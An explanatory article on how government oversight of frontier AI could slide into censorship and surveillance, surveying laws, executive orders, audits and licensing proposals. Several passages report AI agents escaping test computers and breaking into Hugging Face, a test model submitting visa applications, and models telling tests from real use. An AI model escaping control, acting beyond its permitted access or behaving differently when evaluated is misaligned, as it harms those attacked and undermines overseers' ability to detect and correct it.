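# AI safety oversight and the risk of government censorship and surveillance

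## What is the conflict between AI safety oversight and civil liberties?

AI safety oversight is the effort by governments, and bodies acting for them, to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. It includes inspecting AI systems, finding out who builds and uses them, and sometimes stopping a release. It focuses mainly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which laws usually identify by the amount of computing used to train them or by the size of the developer. The conflict with civil liberties arises because people use these same models to read, write and ask questions. An official who can inspect a model, set conditions on its release or demand records of its use may also be able to influence what it tells people, learn what people ask it, or punish a company that has displeased the government.

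### The harms that oversight targets

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey advised by nominees of more than 30 countries and international bodies, describes many risks. Oversight of frontier models aims mainly at the few risks that could kill or injure people on a large scale. One is that models could help people make biological or chemical weapons. Models can already supply expert-level laboratory instructions, and in 2025 several developers put extra safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice make such weapons. Nobody knows how much practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, still hold novices back. The evidence is firmer for cyberattacks. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI, and in one competition an AI agent (a system that carries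 out tasks with little human supervision) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

Loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it, is the least certain of these harms. Drawing on research published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of that time lacked the necessary abilities. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that the company was testing for hacking skill escaped their isolated computers in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without human direction. People did regain control, as OpenAI began shutting the tests down after a security alert on July 19, but the danger is no longer purely hypothetical. Besides OpenAI's account, Fortune (2026) reported a separate 91-page analysis by the research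 firms METR and Redwood Research, though OpenAI had requested it and limited it to the events of July 7 to 13.

### A machine and a medium

People who want binding rules for AI often compare it with aircraft and medicines. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called cars, airplanes and drugs the best analogy, at least for now, and proposed that frontier models undergo technical testing modeled on that of the US Federal Aviation Administration. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he wanted auditors to examine cyber and biological risks, the automation of research in dangerous fields, and the chance of a model escaping human control, and he wanted governments to be able to block a model that failed.

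The comparison with aircraft inspection holds for the damage a model can do, but not for what the inspector has to examine. An aircraft inspector checks whether a wing will bear its load, which has nothing to do with anyone's opinions. An examiner who wants to know whether a language model will help someone make a nerve agent has to question it and read its replies, and the usual remedy for a bad result is to train the model to refuse. Hardly anyone objects to that for nerve agents. But the same training works for any subject, including a massacre that a government wants forgotten or a minister's finances, so a rule about how a model behaves can also restrict speech.

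Records of AI use also raise a privacy problem, because people ask chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and politics, and the provider's computers receive every word. Banks in the United States must already keep certain records of their customers' transactions, and de Mello Barreto (2025), in *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, considered whether a similar duty could work for AI. But conversations with an AI system, unlike bank records, can directly expose intimate thoughts and personal relationships. A government can check a developer's safety work without watching the developer's customers, but catching a customer who is trying to build a weapon requires looking at what customers type. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week, according to Bengio and colleagues, and nearly all of them have nothing to do with weapons.

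An AI model is more a medium for speech in some uses than in others. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running code, not communicating with a reader, and a rule that kept such agents off the internet during tests would restrict nobody's speech. Help with a biological weapon, however, consists largely of words, so a safety rule against one of the gravest harms on the list comes closest to a rule about what may be said.

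### Where a government could step in

A government could intervene at each stage of developing and running an AI model. Developers first collect and filter an enormous quantity of text, images and other data. In pre-training, software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, until the model has picked up the patterns in that data. This takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, whose processing power is called compute. A government can restrict who buys the chips or require data-centre owners to establish who is renting them. In post-training, developers reward some kinds of answer and penalise others. This stage provides much of the model's alignment, the training and controls that make it behave as its developer intends, including its refusals. A demand about what the model may say would take effect here. Before release, the developer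 checks the model for dangerous capabilities in pre-deployment testing, and a government could ask for the results or forbid release until it has seen them. The finished model usually runs in a data centre, which receives users' questions over the internet. A filter may check each question before the model replies, and the company can keep a copy of both the question and the reply. Officials could ask the company for a stricter filter, the stored conversations, or the closure of somebody's account.

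The later controls do not work on open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights and nobody can recall them or see how people use them. Togelius (2023) made a broader objection in *AI safety regulation threatens our digital freedoms*. He argued that AI methods change quickly and that any of them can in principle run on ordinary computers, so regulators would end up having to monitor what people do on their laptops and phones to be effective. That conclusion does not yet follow for the most capable models. Building one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars and takes more chips than any hobbyist could assemble, so regulators can focus on a small number of companies and data centres. However, Bengio and colleagues report that two techniques have reduced the dependence on such large sites: distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a stronger one,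 and training spread over many locations. If that continues, Togelius's objection will become stronger for models somewhat behind the frontier, because a government that wanted to keep control of them would have to monitor many more private machines.

### The vocabulary of the dispute

A public library offers everyday examples of the most important terms because, like AI, it raises both safety and civil liberties concerns, as a building that can burn down and a place where people read.

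An oversight power is a government's legal or practical ability to inspect, set conditions on, delay, stop or punish the development or use of AI. A fire inspector who may enter a library and close it has this kind of power. Licensing forbids an activity until an authority permits it, as when a library cannot open a new reading room until the inspector approves it. Neither the power to close the building nor the licensing rule has to involve the library's books.

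Censorship is government action, taken directly or through a company, that suppresses or alters expression because of its content, as when a town council orders a novel off the shelves for its politics. Prior restraint is a government order or permit rule that stops expression before it occurs, such as a council's ban on next week's lecture. Fining the lecturer afterwards would not be prior restraint, though it could still be censorship. The categories can overlap. For example, a law requiring a permit to release a language model would be licensing, and anyone who regards the model's answers as expression would also call it prior restraint.

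Surveillance is the systematic collection of information about what identifiable people do, say or ask, such as a weekly report to the police of who borrowed which library books. Mission creep is the use of a power for purposes other than those that justified it, as when a library keeps borrowing records to chase overdue books and tax investigators are reading them a few years later. Jawboning is informal government pressure on a company to do what officials could not lawfully order. Similarly, a mayor who has no right to remove a novel from a library might pressure the librarian by mentioning that her budget is due for review.

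Jawboning is especially hard to prove, because the company can nearly always give its own reason for removing content. An American case that did not involve AI shows what kind of evidence can help. In October 2025 Apple removed Eyes Up, an app for sharing videos of immigration officers at work, and Facebook disabled a Chicago group with the same purpose. Both companies cited their own content rules. Judge Jorge Alonso's decision, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Government Likely Violated First Amendment* (2026), relied on the fact that both companies had previously reviewed the material and found it acceptable. Facebook's moderators had removed only five of the Chicago group's thousands of posts and tens of thousands of comments. Then Attorney General Pam Bondi announced that Facebook had acted after "outreach" from the Justice Department, and that the department had demanded that Apple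 take down a similar app. Alonso found in April 2026 that the plaintiffs were likely to succeed, and Reason's *Judge Says DOJ and DHS Likely Coerced Tech Firms* (2026) quotes him as accepting "thinly veiled threats" as sufficient evidence. The government later settled, according to AppleInsider's *Trump administration backs down after pushing Apple to pull ICE tracking app* (2026). The plaintiffs would have had much less evidence if officials had not publicly described their role.

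### Who presses which side

Libertarians are prominent among those who worry that AI safety oversight threatens civil liberties. Writing for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argued in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and puts protected expression at risk. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), from the free-speech group Foundation for Freedom Online, likens the organisations that test AI models to a "censorship industry" that the group believes grew up around social media. Its evidence is the past jobs, opinions and funding of the people involved, which may justify watching them but does not show that they have suppressed anything. Developers of open-source AI share the concern because a licensing rule could stop them from publishing models for anyone to use. Togelius, an AI researcher,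 wrote in their defence that freedom of speech includes a "freedom to compute".

Some people who work on AI risk share this concern. De Mello Barreto, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, treats widespread government surveillance as a risk comparable to catastrophic misuse. Three analysts at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute went further in Open Forum's *'AI safety' also means protection from authoritarian abuse*, asking that the definition of AI safety include protection from the state. In US politics, administrations of both parties have been accused of jawboning. Techdirt's *Court To Bondi* (2026) recalls the hearings that Republican congressman Jim Jordan held on the subject and Missouri's lawsuit over pressure on social-media companies under President Biden, which failed in the Supreme Court for lack of evidence of coercion. The officials in the Eyes Up case served President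 Trump.

Those calling for oversight include some of the companies, many researchers who study catastrophic risk, and commentators who distrust the companies. Amodei wants binding rules. OpenAI published a "blueprint" for governing AI in June 2026, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, has since asked for a "lighter touch". *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026), a column in the Los Angeles Times, took this as a sign that the industry welcomes only the regulation it has designed, but still argued for regulation. There is good reason to suspect commercial motives, because cheaper open-weight models are catching up with those of the big American laboratories. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute raised this conflict of interest in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, but he thought that many of the safety views were "very genuinely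 held".

### Three questions that people run together

Much of the disagreement comes from using evidence about one question to answer another. This could happen in a debate over whether the government should have the power to hold back a new model for a month while its examiners test it. Fortune (2026) reported that an executive order of June 2026 set up a framework for vetting the most advanced systems for up to a month before release.

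Whether officials could misuse a power to delay the release of AI models depends on the grounds on which they may delay a model, what they get to see, and whether a court can review the decision. If the law lets them delay a release without giving reasons, they could do so because of the model's answers about the president. Almost any power worth having can be abused in some way, so a critic who finds a way to abuse this one has shown where it needs a safeguard, but not yet that it is a bad idea.

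The evidence on whether officials would probably misuse oversight powers includes what they have done with comparable powers, what they stand to gain, and how likely they are to get caught. The Eyes Up case is good evidence that senior officials will pressure technology companies over material they dislike, but weaker evidence about technical staff who test models for a narrow list of dangers.

Whether doing without the power would be worse depends on the harm on both sides, and Bengio and colleagues explain why this is hard to estimate. They describe an "evidence dilemma": a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for proof may leave people exposed. The Los Angeles Times column gives examples of waiting. Doctors had identified black lung in coal miners by the middle of the nineteenth century, but federal oversight of coal dust began in 1969.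 That is a strong argument against delay, but acting early carried less risk there than it would for AI, because dust rules do not threaten free speech. Byrne (2026), in *Who Aligns the Aligners?*, a lawyer's response to Amodei, sees no evidence that AI will destroy humanity or that state control would be the right response if it threatened to. The attack on Hugging Face does not show that AI will destroy humanity, but it makes it harder to argue that nothing needs overseeing.

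Safety testing may catch less than its supporters hope. Bengio and colleagues found that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, which could leave a dangerous ability undetected. An oversight power that misses the harm has little benefit but carries a risk of abuse. However, a government without formal powers over AI companies can still pressure them privately. De Mello Barreto warned that companies without clear legal boundaries may comply too readily with official requests and expose their users' information when no law requires it.

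## What would each oversight power let a government see or stop?

Governments already hold several formal powers over AI developers, and politicians and campaigners have proposed stronger ones. The mildest require a company to publish documents, while the most severe would forbid it to train a model at all. An official can misuse a power only if it provides information about somebody or a way to stop something, and the powers differ widely in how much of each they provide.

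### Published safety plans and incident reports

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for testing their models and guarding against catastrophic risk, and a report with each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The full duties apply only to the handful of companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows the same approach but requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists both laws, along with Illinois's SB 315, as transparency legislation that Anthropic helped to pass.

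SB 53 requires companies to tell California how they plan to manage danger and what has gone wrong, but it gives the state no power to hold back a model. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, such as a company not following its own published plan. An attorney general who disliked a company could therefore look for places where it broke its plan and ignore the same lapse at a rival. The damage would be modest, because companies of this size can afford the fine and defend themselves in court.

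Incident reports become more sensitive when they go to officials with other powers. In October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. Its leaders include Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael will build a system for companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards). The Force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, but its leaders warned companies that week that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". The Force will also consider whether to require such reports by law, according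 to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

The Justice Department has set up its own task force to organise its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and be its main contact with the Super Intelligence Force, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). A company that promptly reports a mistake may therefore be giving evidence to people who can investigate it. A report of a jailbreak may also contain what a customer typed, so a reporting duty on a few developers could expose some of their users unless the rules require companies to remove identifying details. But many incidents involve no customer, such as the Super Intelligence Force's first case, which concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

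### Audits

An audit checks whether a company's safety controls work as the company claims. On September 29, 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has no legal force. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* describes its four layers: each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor, and appoint a board committee to oversee the other three. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method.

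Formally, the government learns almost nothing from these audits, because the auditors report to the company's board. But officials are following the work closely. On December 3 they met the signatories and set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027.

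As long as companies choose and pay their own auditors, those auditors are more likely to be too lenient than politically biased. That could change, because the accord's text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If a law let officials decide who may conduct audits, an official could threaten to withdraw an auditor's authorisation unless it gave a disfavoured company a harsh verdict. The accord's wording would give that auditor wide discretion, because it asks companies to monitor the alignment of their models "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", which leaves the list of areas open.

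### Testing before release

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, created the current American scheme for testing AI models before deployment. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs officials to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the government helps choose. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The public could wait considerably longer than a month,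 because the 30 days come before the release to partners.

The government may learn much more than a model's test scores. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, expects that participating companies could face probing questions about a model's design, its training data and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The order requires protection for confidential information and intellectual property, but the briefing warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers. It also notes that agencies would examine models for offensive as well as defensive uses, so the NSA could both examine a model and be one of its most eager users.

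The order limits the classified tests to cyber capabilities, which should keep examiners from testing a model's politics. But an examiner with access to the model could still ask it about the president, and outsiders would have trouble finding out. In September 2026, a coalition letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked Trump to release the framework for these reviews, which the administration had kept confidential. There is good reason to keep the test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn from them. But that doesn't justify keeping secret the rules about what examiners may ask, how long they may take and who sees the answers.

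The European Union can require developers to let it test their models. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may extend to the source code. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer that refuses to cooperate risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These legal powers are far more coercive than the American scheme, but the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of each demand for information, and a developer can challenge a fine at the EU's Court of Justice.

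### Evaluators inside companies

A tester who receives a finished model cannot observe its development. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests, so a check just before release could have come too late to prevent the attack. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with continuing access to its systems and staff, might notice such a danger during development. Embedded evaluators could also compare a model's test results with its behaviour in everyday work, which could help when a model recognises that it is being tested.

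Bank supervision is a precedent. The US Federal Reserve assigns dedicated teams of examiners to follow the largest banks' affairs throughout the year. According to Hindustan Times, Clayton has pointed to risk-management models used by the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission as guides for AI, though that is not the same as proposing to station examiners in AI companies.

An embedded evaluator may not be able to stop anything, but would probably learn more than any other kind of overseer. Besides unreleased models, the evaluator might see internal arguments about safety, plans for new products, and a lawyer's advice on whether to sue the government. This would expose the company's employees rather than its customers, unless the evaluator could also open stored conversations. Officials who wanted to punish a company could ask its evaluator what the company feared most.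 The risk therefore depends heavily on who employs evaluators and whom they may talk to. An evaluator from a private research group who reports only on specified dangers is much less useful to such officials than a government employee who reports on whatever seems interesting.

### Permission to release a model

Amodei's framework of June 2026 would let the government block a model's release, but only over the dangers tested for, such as biological weapons and loss of control. A government agency, or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects, would test any model above a set amount of compute. Amodei also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", which acknowledges that an official might want to block a model for reasons other than those dangers.

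Limiting the grounds for a refusal would make it harder to reject a model because of its opinions, but it would do less to prevent delay. An official with no lawful reason to reject a model could still ask for another round of tests while the developer loses customers to a competitor, then suggest that the review might go faster if the model were less critical of the minister. A deadline would help, particularly if the model could go on sale once it passed, but this automatic approval would also let a dangerous model through whenever the examiners were too short of staff to finish in time.

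The direct burden would fall on a few developers. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its own dominance. A compute threshold partly addresses that accusation by exempting small companies. But the next company to reach the frontier would not be exempt, and it would have to pay for testing before it earned as much as an established rival.

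A bill Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in September 2026 would go further, creating a new federal agency and adding prison terms. The threat of prison would give officials more power over companies, even if no court ever imposed a sentence. Executives can treat a fine as a business expense and contest it for years, but few would treat a criminal charge against themselves that way, so they would be more likely to comply with a doubtful demand.

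### How a voluntary scheme can work as a licence

Executive Order 14409 provides that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. Officials can still use powers they have under other laws, and a later clause expressly preserves every department's existing legal authority. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. Some officials had earlier likened their plans to an "FDA for AI", after the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether medicines may go on sale. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reads the final text as explicitly forbidding that approach, but the clause only prevents officials from citing the frontier models section as authority for it.

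Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, calls the scheme voluntary in form but stresses the extent of its administrative apparatus, including the classified benchmarks and a government-managed review period. That apparatus alone does not amount to a licensing requirement, but a company will treat an optional review as compulsory when it expects refusal to cost more than waiting. Suppose it sees a one-in-ten chance that skipping the review will lead the government to shut its model down, at a cost of $1 billion. The expected loss is $100 million, so the company will accept any delay that costs less, although no law requires it to wait. Officials can create this pressure without threatening anyone if they have punished a company once before or seem likely to punish one.

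Soon after the order, the government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, had thought when Trump signed the order that it created a de facto licensing regime. In *Leviathan Waking*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he concludes from the episode that every frontier developer needs "an explicit green light" in practice. Ball describes himself as predisposed to sympathise with the administration, so his criticism is hard to dismiss as partisan. But one case can't show that this is true of the whole industry. Anthropic was already in a bitter dispute with the administration, and Ball repeatedly points out how little is publicly known about what each side asked for. A company on better terms with the White House might skip the review without consequences. Refusing to join the accord was evidently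 possible too, since Hindustan Times lists the chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon among those who attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

If Ball is right, the informal licence is worse than a formal one in that it gives companies fewer protections. The FDA can reject a drug only for reasons set out in statute. It has to explain its objections in writing, and the company can appeal within the agency and then to the courts. A company that seeks informal approval for an AI model has none of these protections, and may not know which official's approval it needs. The disclaimer of licensing can also weaken the company's position, because a judge asked to review a refusal may find that there was no formal refusal. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress might consider how the action against Anthropic affects other companies' compliance.

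### Recall of a released model

Recall affects people who have already built a model into their work. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to restrict a general-purpose model, withdraw it from the market or recall it, and can fine a developer that does not comply. Amodei also wants governments to be able to reverse a release. The case for this power is strong, because some dangers will appear only after millions of people have tried a model. Without it, examiners could not correct a mistaken approval, which would give them a reason to delay every release.

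A government could also use recall against a model that had embarrassed it. The AI Act's concept of systemic risk includes harm to society as a whole, and an official could try to apply it to much unwelcome speech. Recall is hard to hide because users notice when a model disappears, whereas people outside a company may never hear of a model that officials delayed. An official who wants to influence a model's answers without a public argument would therefore do better to mention the possibility of a recall than to order one.

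### Limits on training and research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that sees superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, has drafted a treaty under which governments would intervene much earlier. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of SB 53's threshold. Governments would track AI chips and check how they were being used, and clusters with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips could run only under monitoring. The treaty would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify.

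These limits make sense given MIRI's view of the danger. Blocking a release does not stop a model from escaping its developer's computers, and a ban on large training runs would soon fail if researchers kept finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Amodei does not support such measures now, but he accepts that AI may become like "weaponizable nuclear materials" and need more aggressive controls than those he has proposed.

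This power would restrict liberty much more than any other considered here. A company or university that owned a few racks of chips would have to let inspectors check what it computed. A ban on research would apply to people who had never trained a large model, including a graduate student with a new idea for making training cheaper. To enforce the ban, governments would need to know what scientists were working on and stop some of them from publishing, which would restrict speech even if every official acted in good faith. An official could also abuse the ban by classifying a critic's work as dangerous, and the critic might be unable to respond without publishing the forbidden material.

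### What brings a person within a power's reach

| Power and example | What the government learns | What it can stop | Whom it touches | A direct misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published plans and incident reports: SB 53, RAISE Act | Safety plans and serious accidents | Nothing | A few large developers, and users whose conversations appear in reports | Suing a disfavoured company over lapses that officials overlook elsewhere |
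| Audits: White House Accord | Little, unless officials obtain the auditors' reports | Nothing | The six signatories | Pressing an auditor for a harsh verdict |
| Pre-deployment testing: Executive Order 14409, EU AI Act | A model's abilities, weaknesses and possibly its training data | Nothing formally under the US order | Developers of the most capable models | Secretly testing a model's political answers |
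| Embedded evaluators: bank supervision as a precedent | Unreleased models and internal decisions | Nothing directly | Employees of a few developers | Using an evaluator as an informant |
| Permission to release: Amodei's framework | Results of compulsory tests | A new model | A few developers, and everyone waiting for the model | Delaying approval until the model's answers change |
| Recall: EU AI Act | Evidence about a model already in use | An existing model | The developer and all the model's users | Threatening withdrawal after an embarrassing answer |
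| Limits on training and research: MIRI's draft treaty | Who owns AI chips, what they compute and what scientists study | Training and publication | Developers, data centres, universities and individual researchers | Classifying a critic's research as dangerous |

The number of people a power affects depends more on what triggers it than on how severe it is. SB 53 applies to companies with high revenue and very large training runs, which a government can identify without reading any conversations. The compute threshold does the most to limit the law's reach, because its subject matter alone would cover far too much. *The Great American AI Act*, a discussion draft of a federal bill from June 2026, defines artificial intelligence to include systems that learn from experience and improve when exposed to data, which would cover an ordinary spam filter.

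Executive Order 14409 covers models based on how capable they are at cyberattacks. This is a better measure of the danger than compute, since a small model can be good at hacking. But the NSA director sets the threshold through a classified process, so outsiders can't easily tell how many models it covers.

A power triggered by content or by users has to cover many more people, because a company can find the few suspicious customers only by examining everyone's questions. A rule requiring cloud companies to identify their customers falls in between, because it can cover all customers or only those who rent enough chips to train a large model.

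A compute threshold protects people from surveillance better than from censorship. Officials who deal only with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't need to know who uses a chatbot. But if they pressure just those three companies into changing an answer, it changes for hundreds of millions of people.

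## How could a safety rule become a censorship rule?

A law about dangerous AI models could give officials power over political speech even if nobody who voted for it wanted that. Critics of AI regulation have argued this in several versions, which together come to six steps:

1. A legislature gives officials power over AI models that could cause "harm" or pose a "risk".
2. Those words are broad.
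3. Officials decide what the words cover.
4. AI companies depend on the officials' goodwill, so they remove doubtful answers before anyone orders them to.
5. The technique that makes a model refuse one topic works for any other.
6. A later government can therefore suppress ideas without passing a new law.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers and executives, argued in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026) that vague terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "autonomy risk" would hand a "fully loaded bazooka" to a future leader who wanted more power. Officials could call a model deceptive for telling users that the government's tariffs are misguided, or a threat to national security for refusing to help with mass surveillance.

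Two AI researchers had made related arguments in 2023, when licensing was a fairly new proposal. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, worried that a licensing board would decide who could build the most powerful technology in the world, and that a company whose secret model supplied most people's information could "censor whatever you please". Togelius expected that any legal definition of advanced AI would have to keep changing as the methods changed, which gives whoever updates the definition repeated chances to widen it.

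Free-speech groups object even to rules that never mention content. In *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Threatens Free Expression*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, Inserra (2024) argued that compliance costs would keep out new companies and leave users with models that follow the established companies' norms. FIRE's *People want AI regulation — but they don't trust the regulators*, an essay by the head of the think tank The Future of Free Speech, attacks "Preemptive Safetyism", or blocking speech before anyone has created it. In a May 2025 FIRE poll, 69% of respondents were at least moderately concerned that the government might use AI rules to silence criticism of elected officials, though the poll doesn't measure how likely such abuse is.

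Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who has spent years calling for oversight of frontier AI, replies that nobody has to be simply for or against government control. Someone can support a law that lets a fire chief close streets for safety and still object if the chief closes them at random and demands bribes. That answers the charge of hypocrisy, but it doesn't address how easily the chief could get away with such abuse, which depends largely on how the law is worded.

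### California's definition of catastrophe

SB 53, the California law that makes large developers publish safety plans, uses narrow words. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

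- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that people can already find in a similar form without an AI model. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

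Suppose a model tells Californians that their governor has mismanaged wildfires and that his evacuation orders are unreliable. Some residents stay at home, 60 of them die, and an official blames the model. The deaths exceed the threshold, and the official might persuade a court that the model's answer contributed to them. But the claim still fails, because criticising a governor is not on the list of acts.

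An official could make a better argument from the words about evading control, which come closest to the "autonomy risk" that worries Patel. A public agency can be a model's user, so if a model refused to analyse surveillance footage, the agency might say that the model had evaded its user's control. The agency would still have to connect the refusal to mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage, and explain how a model that refuses because its developer trained it to refuse is out of control. The argument is weak but not absurd, and the legislature could have prevented it by stating that a refusal does not count as evasion.

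An official could not use SB 53 to remove an AI model's answer, even after winning the argument about what the law's words mean. The companies' own safety plans, which the state can enforce with fines, would be more useful to an official who wanted to censor. If a company promised to prevent "manipulation," the attorney general could enforce a term much vaguer than any in the statutory definition.

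Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, opposed an earlier California bill, SB 1047. He supports SB 53, according to Wiblin, although he generally wants governments to let problems take shape before regulating them.

### A phrase that fits any criticism

If the law used the phrase "harmful content" instead, the same official could easily make a case against criticism of the evacuation orders, because it could reduce public trust. The law could apply even if nobody had died, since the phrase sets no minimum amount of harm and doesn't name a specific act.

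A safety rule against any "threat to social stability" would be especially easy to use for censorship. The phrase resembles wording in China's 2023 rules for generative AI. Criticism threatens a government's stability only if it persuades people, so officials would have the strongest case against the most convincing critics.

A safety rule might also restrict a model's accurate statements. *The Mechanics of Government Censorship*, a Senate Commerce Committee report from an investigation that Senator Ted Cruz led, quotes the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) as defining "malinformation" as information that is "factual, but used out of context to mislead, harm, or manipulate". A correct statement that a bank is short of money could fall under that definition if an official thought it lacked context.

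A company can challenge a formal order in court, where a judge may reject the officials' reading of a phrase. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, American judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. A judge applying SB 53 could ask which weapon the model helped to make and how the 50 people came to harm, but would have little to check when applying a term like "harmful content". No judge will review the matter if officials get what they want without issuing an order.

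### What CISA did without a power over speech

Congress created CISA in 2018 to protect government networks and critical infrastructure, such as power grids, from physical and cyber threats. Both chambers passed the bill unanimously, and it gave the agency no express power over speech. But the Obama administration had already classed election systems as critical infrastructure, and officials at the Department of Homeland Security had moved from protecting those systems to countering disinformation about elections.

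In 2020, local election officials sent CISA social-media posts that they considered false, and CISA forwarded them to the companies. Its staff called this "switchboarding". For example, Maryland's elections board reported some tweets about postal ballots. CISA's Brian Scully passed them to Twitter, which replied that it had acted against them for breaking its rules. The Senate Commerce Committee found no statute that authorised this work.

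The committee calls it censorship, but several of the companies describe it differently. Meta told the committee that "our content moderation decisions are our own". Google said that it judged flagged posts by its own policies, no matter who had reported them, and Reddit said that its dealings with CISA never concerned content. Scully testified that the companies decided under their own rules but would not have moderated the posts if nobody had pointed them out. These accounts are compatible, because a company can sincerely apply its own rule to a post it would otherwise never have noticed. In Missouri's lawsuit, the Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, so it did not decide whether officials had coerced the companies.

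The committee also blames the Biden administration in its report's subtitle, although the switchboarding took place under President Trump. By the 2022 elections, CISA had handed that work to non-profit groups.

The record supports a narrower claim than the committee's, but still a troubling one. Officials with a security mandate came to monitor what Americans said about elections, and they needed no legal power over speech because forwarding emails requires none. A definition like SB 53's can limit officials' orders, but it has much less effect on their requests.

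The Foundation for Freedom Online's comparison of AI safety groups with the counter-disinformation field has one real basis. In August 2020 the Election Integrity Partnership, which Stanford University researchers formed in consultation with CISA, rated social-media companies' rules on election posts. Several companies then changed their rules, and the partnership updated its ratings. The committee sees this as successful pressure, and AI companies could have similar reasons to please the groups that assess them. But the comparison is weaker for a group that checks how well a company protects its models from theft, because the partnership assessed rules about speech. It is much stronger when an assessor rewards a company for refusing to discuss contested subjects.

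### Why companies might not wait for an order

There is some evidence that AI companies follow governments' wishes without a direct order. Inserra notes that Google's research on its Gemini models cites President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the Bletchley Declaration as authorities. Governments signed the declaration at a British summit that year, and it placed no legal duty on Google. According to FIRE, Google also restricted what Gemini would say about India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, after the Indian government accused the company of breaking the law.

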